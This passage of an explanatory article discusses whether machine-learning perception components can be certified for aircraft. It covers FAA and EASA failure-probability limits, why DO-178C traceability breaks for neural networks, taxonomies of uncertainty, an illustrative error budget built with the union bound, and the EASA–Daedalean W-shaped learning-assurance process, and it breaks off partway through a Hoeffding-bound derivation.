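# Can machine-learning systems be certified for aircraft? Listing, bounding and managing their uncertainty

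## How aircraft systems are certified and why machine learning does not fit

Aircraft certification is how an aviation authority decides whether an aircraft's design is safe enough to carry the public. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does it in the European Union. They approve a whole design by issuing a type certificate, and every system on board, from the brakes to the autopilot's software, has to pass as part of that approval.

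Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out its behaviour. Engineers collect examples, such as photographs taken on approach with the runway marked in each, and an optimisation program adjusts the numbers in a mathematical function until its answers on the examples are close to the right ones. The function is usually a neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers are its weights. A learned component is any part of a system whose behaviour was produced this way. Aircraft makers want learned components mainly for jobs that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as finding a runway in a camera image. But certification was developed for software that people write line by line to meet a written list of requirements.

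### What a certificate states

A type certificate records a finding that the design complies with published rules. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) notes that American law charges the FAA with setting "minimum standards" for aircraft. The rules for large aeroplanes are part 25 of the aviation regulations in the United States and CS-25 in Europe. A manufacturer certified in one that wants approval in the other has to satisfy both sets of rules wherever they differ, or get an exemption, so the authorities have been aligning them since the early 1990s.

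Some of the rules are very general. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, for example, requires equipment to be "of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function". The rule that matters most for learned components is 25.1309, which covers nearly every system on the aeroplane and limits how often a malfunction may occur according to the harm it would do. It applies these limits to failure conditions, meaning effects on the aircraft and the people in it, whatever combination of faults caused them. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one means of compliance, a method the authority accepts for showing that a design meets the rule, but applicants may propose another.

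The table lists the grades of failure condition and the highest acceptable probability of each per flight hour. The letters are development assurance levels (DALs), which set how rigorously engineers must develop an item, based on the worst failure it could cause. They run from A, the strictest, to E, for items with no effect on safety.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Large aeroplane | Light single-engine aeroplane |
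|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³, DAL D | 10⁻³, DAL D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵, DAL C | 10⁻⁴, DAL C |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷, DAL B | 10⁻⁵, DAL C |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹, DAL A | 10⁻⁶, DAL C |

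Each limit applies to an average, which is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the life of the whole fleet divided by the fleet's total flying hours. The FAA allows some slack in the smallest limits, so a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour dates from the 1960s, when the British authority was working on Concorde. It took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left one per ten million hours for all systems together. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so the British assumed that an aeroplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

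These limits still allow some risk. A thousand aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, would fly 90 million hours in total. A single catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would have about a 9 per cent chance of occurring in that time. A hundred such conditions would be expected to cause about nine accidents. The FAA says the numbers are not accident-rate goals, and it has kept them because aircraft designed with their help have proved acceptably safe in service. It also does not accept the calculation as sufficient on its own. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is calculated to be, and a result below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

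The same reasoning applies to small aircraft but starts from a higher accident rate. FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* starts from one fatal accident per ten thousand hours for light single-engine aeroplanes in restricted visibility. It attributes a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems and divides that allowance among ten catastrophic failure conditions instead of a hundred, so the limit for each is 10⁻⁶ per hour. The limit tightens to 10⁻⁷ and then 10⁻⁸ for heavier and more complex classes, and to 10⁻⁹ for commuter aircraft, whose limits and assurance levels match the large-aeroplane column above. The circular dates from 2011, but the current industry practice for small aircraft, ASTM's *F3309/F3309M-24* (2024), still lists it as a reference. A learned landing aid whose failure would be catastrophic needs level A on an airliner but typically only level C on a four-seat piston aeroplane, where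 the limit is a thousand times looser.

### A number for hardware, rigour for software

Four industry standards cover the work, and *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how they fit together. ARP4761A covers safety assessment. Engineers work out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or worked incorrectly, and grade the resulting failure conditions. ARP4754B covers system development, including requirements, architecture, any redundancy or monitors, and the assignment of a development assurance level (DAL) to each item. DO-178C then applies to software items and DO-254 to complex electronics.

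Engineers can apply the probability limits to random hardware failures but not to mistakes in software. A pump or a circuit board fails at random, and service records give its failure rate. Engineers feed such rates into a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a given failure condition, and compare the result with the limit. Software does not wear out. A mistake in it is present in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever the triggering inputs occur, so a second computer running the same program offers no protection against it. The FAA therefore distinguishes a failure, which stops a part from working as intended, from an error, which is a mistake by a person, including a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Exhaustive testing can find the errors in a simple system. A complex system has too many states to test, so the applicant may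 turn to development assurance, a planned set of activities that gives adequate confidence that people have found and corrected the errors.

So software is not assigned a failure rate. In its reply to comments on a 2016 rule proposal, EASA explained that for development errors, a level of confidence in the development process, such as DAL A, replaces the objective "extremely improbable". Airbus had objected that a DAL is not a safety objective, and EASA accepted the objection only in part. Mistakes by pilots and mechanics have no assigned probability either, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate one.

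An invented example shows what the rigour consists of. Suppose requirement 47 for a landing-gear warning is "the warning shall sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet and the gear is not locked down". A programmer writes a line of code that checks the two conditions and tags it with the number 47. A tester, working from the requirement, writes three cases: 400 feet with the gear unlocked (warning), 600 feet with the gear unlocked (no warning), and 400 feet with the gear locked (no warning). Together they satisfy modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the measure of test thoroughness that DO-178C prescribes for the most critical software, because they show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. A reviewer who did not write the code then traces the requirement to its code and tests, and traces the code and tests back to the requirement. Any line of code without a requirement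 must be removed or justified.

That backward check, from code to requirement, is the main guard against unintended behaviour, because if every line of a program serves a stated requirement, there is little room for behaviour that nobody specified.

### What breaks with a neural network

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel applied as much of this process as they could to a network that finds airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera while the aircraft taxis. The same network would need a different level in each of the three uses they considered, because the level depends entirely on what an error would lead to. A system that only reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them would need level D. One that spots a "do not enter" sign, warns the crew and then brakes would need level C, and one that guides an aircraft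 with no pilot would need B or A.

Dmitriev and his co-authors concluded that every applicable development and verification objective of DO-178C can be met for level D. They wrote numbered requirements, treated the training images as part of those requirements, put both through peer review, and sorted the test images into folders named after the requirement each group tested. Their evidence was thin, about 500 simulator images and 50 real frames from online videos, but they were demonstrating a method. Level D is feasible because it does not require examining the internal structure of the code. From level C upwards, the standard also calls for low-level requirements, detailed enough to write code from, and for structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests execute. They found both problematic for a network and could only list possible substitutes.

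The first difficulty is the specification. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that no text or model can define every way a runway may look across all sensors, weather and light. Developers instead use millions of images in the hope that these will complete the requirements. Someone must then show that the images represent the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of altitude, light, weather and runway type in which the component is meant to work. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe describes what is missing as an actionable specification, one precise enough to deduce what would count as wrong behaviour. Goodloe's example is that gigabytes of bird photographs do not define what makes something a hummingbird.

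The training images are incomplete, and the weights are not traceable. A trained network is one very large arithmetic expression, and nobody can name the requirement that a particular weight serves, so the backward check from weights to requirements cannot be done. Vidot and colleagues conclude that training can leave behaviour that no one requested, for instance because of mislabelled or unbalanced data, and that the usual activities can neither measure nor prevent it.

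Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but the figure is not very informative. The code that runs a network is mostly loops of multiplication and addition, so a few images will execute nearly all of it. Researchers have proposed instead counting the neurons (the network's computing units) that a test set activates. Goodloe finds that target easy to reach and not very meaningful. Covering both conditions in the gear warning showed that the tests had tried both reasons for it to sound or stay silent, but activating every neuron does not show anything comparable about a network.

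DO-178C also treats a failed test as evidence of a defect, which a programmer then fixes. The sign reader's requirements instead allow some errors by setting a minimum detection precision of 95 per cent, a figure that Dmitriev and colleagues chose arbitrarily for the exercise. With one sign in view of a camera running at ten frames a second, that allows one wrong frame every two seconds on average. The network scored above 99 per cent in their tests, which could still mean one wrong frame every ten seconds. There is no line of code to correct for a wrong frame, and retraining changes all the weights together, so it can fix the error on one image while causing an error on another. The choice of measure also affects safety. Dmitriev and colleagues counted the share of real signs that the network found, so detecting a sign that isn't there does not lower the main score, and a separate set of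 images is needed to catch that kind of mistake.

Work on DO-178C could fill some of these gaps, and regulators and standards bodies have been writing rules for learned components. But the existing standards do not cover collecting data, labelling it or training on it, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) observe in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, written for a mainly French group of manufacturers and researchers. On its web page *Technical Discipline*, the FAA acknowledges that assurance in this area "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". That remark follows a description of systems that keep improving while in service, which are even harder to certify. Most certification research excludes such systems and deals with frozen models, whose parameters do not change after approval and installation.

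### A frozen network is deterministic

People often also object that neural networks are non-deterministic. Delseny and colleagues come close to this objection when they call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and contrast them with classical, essentially deterministic software. This is right as a description of training, which typically starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data will generally yield two different networks.

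Training involves randomness, but the trained model installed in the aircraft is a fixed expression, so the same image produces the same output every time and in every aircraft of the fleet. The computer that runs the model can still introduce variation. Adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result, and programs that share a multicore processor can delay one another. These effects come from the platform and also occur with conventional software. In *AMC 20-193* (2022), on multicore processors, EASA asks applicants to show that determinism "is still guaranteed" when they use features the guidance does not cover.

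Critics are usually concerned about predictability, and they have a point. European rules require equipment used by the crew to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way where it matters for operating the aircraft. A network that always gives the same output for the same input can still be unpredictable, because no one can tell from its weights how it will respond to a new image, and an alteration too small for a person to notice can change its answer.

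Because the network is deterministic, the probability in its "error rate" comes from variation in the images it receives. The camera never delivers exactly the same image twice, and the network gets some of them wrong. An error rate therefore describes the network together with a particular mix of airports, seasons and lighting. If that mix changes, the rate changes too, even though the network's weights stay the same.

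### Two kinds of uncertainty, two kinds of function

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world. Rain on the lens may blur a sign until the pixels fit a B as well as an 8, and then no amount of training will let the network tell the two apart from that image. The uncertainty about which image will arrive next is also aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, and more data or better analysis can reduce it. If the training set contains no snow, engineers don't know how the network handles a snow-covered runway, but they could find out. Uncertainty about the true error rate is also epistemic, since any finite test only estimates that rate.

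Conventional certification largely separates randomness from ignorance. Hardware failure rates describe random events. A development assurance level (DAL) addresses ignorance about whether a program contains a given mistake, by requiring enough rigour to give confidence that it does not. The separation is imperfect, since a failure rate can also be wrong, and the FAA asks applicants who cannot validate critical data to add extra conservatism or show that the conclusion does not depend on the data. A learned component combines the two kinds of uncertainty, because it has an error rate, as hardware does, but its errors come from its design, as they do in software.

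The severity of this problem depends on what the system does. A perception function turns raw sensor data into a statement about the world, such as "there is a runway here". A decision function takes such statements and chooses an action. Goodloe's example of a decision function is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that recommends horizontal and vertical manoeuvres. Engineers already know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can specify what a correct answer looks like and check a network against it. This is easier because the inputs are a modest set of quantities such as distances, headings and speeds. The sign reader takes in an image of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, which makes 49,152 numbers, and no one has a formula that defines a sign in terms of those numbers. Engineers can require that a slight change to the image not change the label, but that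 requirement does not specify which label is correct.

Unfortunately, the demand for machine learning is in perception, which pilots do by eye and which conventional software does worse than any other part of flying. Some people have therefore proposed licensing perception networks by examination, as authorities license pilots. Goodloe considers the idea reasonable but far from ready. A pilot's licence also depends on a minimum age, an apprenticeship, and years in which instructors can weed out candidates who handle chaotic situations badly. No one understands what these contribute well enough to require the equivalent from a machine.

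The remaining option is the safety assessment, which has used probabilities since Concorde. A safety analyst can treat a frozen network like a pump, as a part that fails at some rate, and ask for an upper limit on that rate under stated assumptions. A software engineer sees the same network as a design full of unlocated mistakes, identical in every copy. Existing guidance partly supports both views. The FAA will consider methods other than its own, so the analyst's approach is not ruled out. But it counts an acceptable probability figure as "some, but not necessarily sufficient" evidence even for systems whose parts it understands, and directly testing for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would take more hours than anyone could fly. Whether a bounded error rate can replace traced correctness remains an open question.

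## Listing the sources of uncertainty and adding up their bounds

To replace traced correctness with an error rate, someone has to list everything that could make the learned component's output dangerous. Each item needs an upper bound, and the bounds have to combine into one figure that an authority can compare with the limits per flight hour. Safety analysts already do this for hardware with fault trees. It is harder for a neural network because some items, such as a badly worded requirement, have no failure rate.

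*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), a white paper from two German research institutes, proposes building the entire safety argument on estimates of uncertainty. Engineers would identify all relevant sources of uncertainty, estimate the size of each and the reliability of that estimate, and work out how the uncertainties carry through the system's computations. They would then add data, monitors or redundancy until the total uncertainty fell below the level the risk analysis requires. Rueß and Burton concede that engineers do not yet have a full set of methods for doing this.

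### Three classifications

Rueß and Burton group the sources of uncertainty by where they arise. Environmental uncertainty is the possible mismatch between real operating conditions and the scenarios that engineers chose to represent them. They remark that a carmaker learns less about driving from five hours of recordings from a highway in Alaska than from recordings from the Gate of India. Behavioural uncertainty concerns the network itself, which may get even its training examples wrong and may respond unpredictably to new ones.

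*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty* (Kläs, 2018) uses three layers of uncertainty that Kläs and Vollmer had proposed, divided by what an engineer can do about each. Model fit is the error that remains on good data from the model's intended setting, which ordinary testing measures. Data quality is the extra error from blurred, dark or low-resolution inputs, so engineers need to test on degraded data as well. Scope compliance is the chance that the model is working in a setting it was meant for, and engineers have to monitor it in service. A sign reader tested on German roads and then used in the United States is out of scope, even if its model fit is good. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes a software "wrapper" built on these layers, which estimates the uncertainty for each input by combining the chance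 of being out of scope with the effect of poor input quality.

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, locate uncertainty in the environment, the observations of it, the technical system and the safety argument itself. They grade it on a four-level scale taken from the economist Sheila Dow. The lowest level is randomness with a measurable spread, and the second is doubt that a confidence interval expresses. The third is doubt about whether the evidence is complete. At the fourth, nobody understands the situation well enough to define a probability, and only qualitative judgement remains.

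Suppose a camera system fails to detect a white glider over snow. Rueß and Burton would call the uncertainty environmental if the recordings contained no such scene, and behavioural if they did and the network still failed. Kläs and Vollmer would classify it by whether snow was in scope and whether glare had degraded the image. Burton and Herd would also ask how anyone could have known that the recordings contained enough snow.

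Kläs and Vollmer's layers are best suited to adding up bounds, because each layer has its own kind of test. But the layers start from a model and its data, and leave out mistakes in the requirements and in the transfer to flight hardware. Burton and Herd cover both kinds of mistake, so a usable list has to draw on more than one scheme.

### One traffic detector, from intended function to service

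*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, uses the example of a system that detects other aircraft with a camera. A neural network finds the aircraft in the images, and conventional software tracks them. Uncertainty enters at every stage of the report's W-shaped development process, which goes down from requirements through data to training, up to checks on the trained model, down again to installation on the flight computer, and up to checks on the complete system.

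Suppose the requirement is to report every aircraft within three kilometres that is getting closer. Nobody knows whether this covers everything the pilot needs. Its writer may have forgotten paragliders or drones. Burton and Herd call the difference between what people intend and what they specify the semantic gap. Hazard analysis, near-miss reports and review by pilots can narrow it, but the result is a judgement. A broader requirement helps. For a pedestrian detector, Burton and Herd suggest requiring it to detect all obstacles, human or not. The performance measure can also be a poor guide to safety. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) observe that it is often unclear how such measures relate to safety requirements. For example, the share of aircraft found gives a harmless distant aeroplane the same weight as one on a collision course.

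The ODD description may omit conditions that affect the network's errors. Standard vocabularies, known trouble spots and trial flights provide evidence, but whether the list includes every important condition remains a judgement. Longer lists also become impractical to test. Rueß and Burton point out that *n* yes-or-no features divide the conditions into 2ⁿ cells, so twenty features give more than a million.

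Data sampling determines how much of each condition the test includes. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a road-scene detector and found that it detected 65 per cent of the 24,650 people labelled in the images. In fog at dawn or dusk it detected only 5 of 22. They estimate the detection rate in those conditions at 25 per cent, after adding one artificial hit and one artificial miss. Those 22 cases were too few to noticeably affect the overall rate, but if such fog made up a tenth of real operation, the same network would detect about 61 per cent of people overall. A documented random sampling plan and a count for each condition can produce a figure for this uncertainty, but the figure holds only if the mix of conditions in service matches the mix in the plan. Whether it will match is partly a judgement about where customers will fly.

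Labels are the marks that people put on the images to record where the aircraft are. A labeller may overlook a distant aircraft, and if the network overlooks it too, the test counts this as a success. The true error rate is therefore at most the rate at which the network disagrees with the labels plus the rate at which the labels are wrong. A second team can estimate the label error rate by relabelling a random sample. If the best available bound on that rate is one in a thousand, the bound on the true error rate cannot be lower than one in a thousand, however many images the test contains.

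Engineers don't know what the network has learned from its training examples. This matters less to the total uncertainty than the records of how developers used their data, because the engineers test the one frozen model that will fly. Cima and colleagues warn that comparing several models on the same test set needs careful control, since the best-scoring model may owe its score partly to luck on those images. An independent auditor can check which data the developers used for what, and has to judge whether the records are sound.

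If the test set is clean, engineers can also use it to account for the generalisation gap, the difference between the model's error on the data used to build it and its error on new data of the same kind. They can calculate a bound on the error on new data directly from the test results, at a stated confidence level.

The flight computer usually differs from the machines on which the developers trained the network. They may have to reduce the precision of the weights or remove some of them, so the installed version may give different answers. An analysis can prove a limit on the difference because both versions are fixed mathematical expressions. Suppose it proves that their scores never differ by more than 0.01, and the detector reports an aircraft when the score passes 0.5. Then only images that score between 0.49 and 0.51 can change from a detection to a miss or the reverse, and the engineers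 can count how often such images occur.

Cameras also get dirty, scratched and misaligned. Service records can supply failure rates for the camera, as they do for a pump, and tests on blurred or dimmed images show how much the network's performance drops. Kläs notes that a representative sample may contain very few badly degraded images, so engineers may have to make artificial ones. The resulting number then depends partly on a judgement about whether artificial dirt resembles real dirt.

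The world keeps changing after a system is approved. Germany introduced, altered or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017, and Kläs argues that such change is unavoidable in the long term because every test set comes from the past. In aviation, a comparable change would be the arrival of a new type of drone or air taxi. Before approval, engineers can only use their judgment to estimate how fast such changes will come. Monitoring in service will later provide measurements, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) argues for revising confidence in the safety argument as they arrive.

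The final stage is the pilot's use of the output. Pilots may stop looking outside because they trust the detector, or ignore it after too many false alarms. Simulator trials give numbers for the pilots and situations in the trial, and extending them to everyone else takes judgement. Rueß and Burton have a formula for passing from a faulty perception unit to an accident:

P(failure) = P(failure given a fault) × P(fault)

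Suppose a pilot who keeps scanning the sky misses a fifth of the aircraft that the detector fails to report, and a pilot who relies on the detector misses three fifths. With the same detector, three times as many aircraft then go unseen in the second cockpit. The formula also assumes that only a faulty perception unit can cause an accident, but a pilot can also cause one by disregarding a correct warning.

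### The sum

A convenient unit for adding up the bounds is one encounter, in which another aircraft comes close enough that the pilot needs to know about it. The output is dangerous if the detector fails to report that aircraft in time. False alarms would need their own sum. Counting encounters instead of camera frames avoids having to assume how errors in successive frames are related.

If the detector misses an aircraft and the list of sources is complete, at least one of these four events must have occurred:

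- O: the conditions were outside the ODD and the monitor did not flag them.
- E: the conditions were inside the ODD, and the model as tested would have missed the aircraft even with a clean camera.
- I: the version on the flight computer gave a different answer from the tested model.
- S: the camera had degraded and no check had caught it.

The chance that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This is the union bound, and it gives

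P(dangerous output) ≤ P(O) + P(E) + P(I) + P(S)

The inequality holds even if the events are not independent. Fog, for example, might put the aircraft outside its ODD and wet the lens at the same time. The sum counts such overlaps more than once, so with four terms it can be up to four times too high if the events always occur together. If the events are independent and unlikely, the excess is negligible.

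The event E corresponds to a definition by Burton and Herd, who call a component acceptably safe if it behaves correctly on a large enough share of the inputs that satisfy its assumptions, with each input weighted by how likely it is to occur. This calculation excludes inputs that violate the assumptions, so the budget needs O as a separate term. Nobody knows the true weights, so engineers count each test image equally and hope that the estimated failure rate is close to the actual one. Burton and Herd call the possible difference between the two rates the assurance gap.

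Nobody knows the four chances exactly, so the engineers put an upper bound on each, and any of these bounds could be wrong. By the union bound again, the chance δ that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the chances that each individual bound is wrong. Adding δ to the total covers the worst case, in which the detector misses every aircraft if a bound is wrong.

Every figure in this table is invented, including a confidence level of 99.99 per cent for each of the four bounds.

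| Term | How the figure arises | Bound per encounter | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD, undetected | 1 encounter in 100 is outside; the monitor misses 1 in 10 of those | 0.00100 | 51% |
| Error inside the ODD | 0.0003 from testing, 0.0002 for wrong labels | 0.00050 | 26% |
| Flight hardware | Share of images that score close to the threshold | 0.00001 | 0.5% |
| Degraded camera | Camera faults that the self-test misses | 0.00005 | 3% |
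| A bound is wrong | Four bounds, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong | 0.00040 | 20% |
| Total | | 0.00196 | |

About half of the total comes from encounters outside the ODD that the monitor fails to flag. At one relevant encounter every ten flight hours, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. On a light single-engine aeroplane, that would meet the limit of 10⁻³ for a minor failure condition but be twice the limit for a major one. On a large aeroplane, it would be twenty times the limit for a major one. The detector's true failure rate might be much lower, but the evidence would not have demonstrated that.

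The chance of a wrong bound, δ, is small in the table only because the confidence levels are high. With four bounds at 95 per cent, the usual level in scientific work, δ would be 0.2, far larger than the other terms together. At 99.9 per cent it would be 0.004, still more than twice their sum.

Adding δ at full weight is pessimistic, though, because a lucky test sample will usually leave the true rate only a little above its bound. A false assumption, for example that the recordings match the fleet's routes, could leave the true rate almost anywhere. A more basic objection is that a confidence level describes how often a procedure gives a correct bound over many repetitions, whereas this particular bound is either right or wrong for every aircraft in the fleet at once, much like a mistake in software. Adding δ to the other terms treats it as a degree of belief. Engineers who dislike that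 can leave δ out and report two figures, a bound of 0.00156 per encounter and a confidence of at least 99.96 per cent in that bound.

### A term that rests on judgement

The largest term in the table also has the weakest support. To measure how often the monitor misses unfamiliar conditions, engineers need a sample of conditions they did not foresee. Burton and Herd see the same difficulty with detectors for out-of-distribution inputs. These inputs are rare and hard to define, so engineers can have little confidence in figures for how well a detector catches them. In practice, someone would have to judge that "1 in 10" is reasonable.

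If the monitor missed all such encounters, the first term would be 0.01 and the total about 0.011, more than five times the figure in the table. Better testing elsewhere would not make up for that, since cutting the error inside the ODD to a tenth would lower the table's total only from 0.00196 to 0.00151. When a large term is based on judgement, so is the total, even if every other term is proved.

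Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, tried to quantify this effect. They trained a network on German traffic signs, and it recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98 per cent. They then expressed this result in Subjective Logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. This gave 0.975 belief, 0.021 disbelief and 0.004 uncertainty, with a 95 per cent interval from 95.6 to 99.1 per cent. To allow for doubt about something the result depends on, the method multiplies belief and disbelief by the trust in that thing and moves the remainder into uncertainty. Doubt about whether the network's confidence scores were accurate lowered the bottom of the interval to 94 per cent. Doubt about data coverage, the share of listed combinations of conditions that the images include, lowered it much further, to 91 per cent at 99 per cent coverage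 and to 70 per cent at 90 per cent coverage.

The direction of the effect is convincing, but the exact figures are less so. The count of 470 hits and 10 misses does not depend on how accurate the confidence scores are, so it is not obvious why the scores should reduce trust in it. The intervals also come from a rule for discounting trust, and Herd and Burton say that further work must check how well they match real statistical uncertainty.

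*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a complete safety argument, with a separate opinion for each assumption and step of reasoning. This at least allows others to inspect the judgements. But Burton, who also co-wrote the paper on the traffic-sign experiment, had already warned with Rueß that methods for quantifying confidence in an argument can give implausible results, and that safety engineers have no good reason to rely on them without strong evidence that the numbers are trustworthy.

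### A source missing from the list

The sum assumes that a dangerous output can occur only if at least one of the four events does. This is false if, for example, the detector also misses aircraft when a nearby radio transmitter corrupts the image data, and nobody thought of it. The true chance of a dangerous output can then exceed the total by as much as the chance of that interference, even if every figure in the table is correct, at any confidence level. The total also omits risks that the specification leaves out. If the requirement does not cover paragliders, a missed paraglider does not count as a dangerous output and adds nothing to the total.

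Nobody would have evidence for the number to put on a line for "everything else", even though adding that line would make the list complete by definition. Rueß and Burton qualify their instruction to identify "all" relevant sources with the footnote "In a defeasible manner", which means that a claim to have found them all stands only until someone finds another. In their conclusion, they say they omitted the interaction between human operators and automated control.

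Trials of the whole detector avoid part of this difficulty, because a missed aircraft counts as a failure whatever the cause. The measured failure rate will reflect an unlisted fault that is active during the trial, but not one that arises later or only in places the trial didn't cover. The length of a trial also limits how low a failure rate it can demonstrate. Engineers add up separate bounds to reach rates too low for any practical trial to check, and at those rates the result depends entirely on the list being complete.

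## The case for statistical bounds on a learned component

Supporters of statistical bounds want to treat a frozen network the way safety analysts treat a pump, as a part with a measurable failure rate. Engineers would test it on data from the conditions it will fly in, count its errors and calculate an upper limit on its true error rate. They could then design the rest of the system to tolerate errors up to that rate, as they do with a sensor that sometimes gives a bad reading.

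Luuk van Dijk, a physicist who worked at Google and SpaceX before founding the Swiss company Daedalean, has been the most public advocate of this approach. In a 2020 online talk covered by Aviation Today, he called the worry about non-determinism "a bit of a red herring", arguing that a trained system is perfectly reproducible and engineers can analyse it. In his view, developers have to show that their training and test data represent the randomness of the real world well enough.

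Van Dijk also questioned the standard that people apply to learned components, noting that following DO-178C does not guarantee that a program will fail less than once in ten million flight hours. A measured bound would at least provide a numerical limit. Daedalean has also doubted that explaining a network's inner workings can replace tracing code to requirements. In a company video presented in Future Transport News' *Explainable AI* (2022), it proposes instead showing that the network performs well on new data and measuring "domain gaps", the differences between development data and real operation.

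He said that regulators would be making a big mistake if they held a non-deterministic system to a lower standard, and that the public should not be satisfied until developers have proved the higher level of safety they promise.

### Uncertainty that avionics leaves to the pilot

In the same talk, van Dijk said that avionics makers keep uncertainty out of their own systems by rule and leave the pilot to deal with it. For example, a transponder-based collision-avoidance system works from well-defined signals, and the pilot has to look out for gliders without transponders. The aircraft therefore already depends on an unreliable perception system, the pilot's eyes, and van Dijk thinks a learned component should have to be shown to be safer than that.

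Pilots often fail to see other aircraft. In flight tests that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory published in 1991, general-aviation pilots who had no warning of traffic saw the approaching aircraft in 36 of 64 encounters. When they saw it, the median distance was about one nautical mile, which leaves 15 seconds at a closing speed of 240 knots.

Engineers would not need much testing to show that a detector beats that record. If it found the other aircraft in all of 300 independent encounters, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in a hundred. But being better than a pilot is not enough to meet the certification limits. A detector and a pilot may also miss the same small, pale aircraft against a bright sky, so using both may help less than their separate miss rates suggest.

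The comparison is less one-sided for landing. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) cite EASA figures showing that 41 per cent of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing, with perception as the highest human risk factor. But on one of their test flights, at dusk, FAA pilots could see a runway that the camera system failed to find. The camera had a fixed aperture and a short exposure limit, so its images were darker than what the pilots saw.

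### The W-shaped process

Daedalean and EASA worked out how to develop a learned component for this kind of argument in two joint projects, both called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN). The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a camera-based landing aid as its example. It produced the W-shaped process and examined how to guarantee performance on new data. EASA described the project as a first major step in defining learning assurance, the planned activities that show a learned component was built and tested well enough for its use.

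The second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used the traffic detector that Cima and colleagues describe. It covered the move from training computers to flight computers, the uses of explanations, and how conventional tracking software handles a network's errors. Neither project committed EASA to approving anything.

Conventional development follows a V-shaped process, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W-shaped process adds a second V for the data and the learning. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to Daedalean's landing system in a joint study with the FAA, which shows what each step involves.

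1. Requirements management: engineers write down what the network must do and where. The landing system had to find runways between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles away, on descent paths of 2.5 to 8 degrees, in images within set ranges of brightness, contrast and sharpness.
2. Data management: a team collects and labels images from those conditions. It divides them into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set that the developers do not see. At Daedalean, labelling took about 20 seconds an image. The developers inspected a random sample of each batch and could accept or reject the batch, but they could not correct it themselves.
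3. Learning process management: before training starts, the developers fix the performance measures, the target values and the types of network they will consider.
4. Model training: the developers train a network, check it on the validation set, change something and try again. In Daedalean's worked example, the first network memorised its training images and the second learned too little. The third came closer but missed the target. The fourth reached it, with almost equal errors on training and validation data.
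5. Learning process verification: the chosen model faces the test set, and engineers study its worst errors. They also check what it relies on. When Daedalean blurred the runway in an image, the position estimates usually became much worse than when it blurred everything else.
6. Model implementation: engineers convert the model to run on the flight computer.
7. Inference model verification and integration: engineers repeat the tests on the flight computer, check speed and memory use, and analyse how the network's errors pass through the conventional software. A bound calculated from these tests applies directly to the installed version, so it matters less whether the training software was free of mistakes.
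8. Independent data and learning verification: someone checks the records to confirm that no test image was used in development and that the data match the requirements.
9. Requirements verification: engineers test the complete item against its requirements, as they would for any other avionics.

The whole process depends on the assumption that the training, validation and test images are independent samples from the same probability distribution as the images the aircraft will meet in service. The distribution describes how likely each possible image is. Independence means that knowing one image in the sample does not help predict the next. Whether anyone can sample flight conditions this way is disputed, but if they can, the remaining steps of the process use ordinary mathematics.

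### What a test set can prove

Let *p* be the share of images in service that the frozen model would get wrong, where "wrong" might mean placing the runway more than a stated distance from its true position. Engineers test the model on *n* independent images and find *k* errors. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the test result is misleadingly good by more than ε:

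P(p ≥ k/n + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the accepted chance of a wrong bound, and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with confidence of at least 1 − δ:

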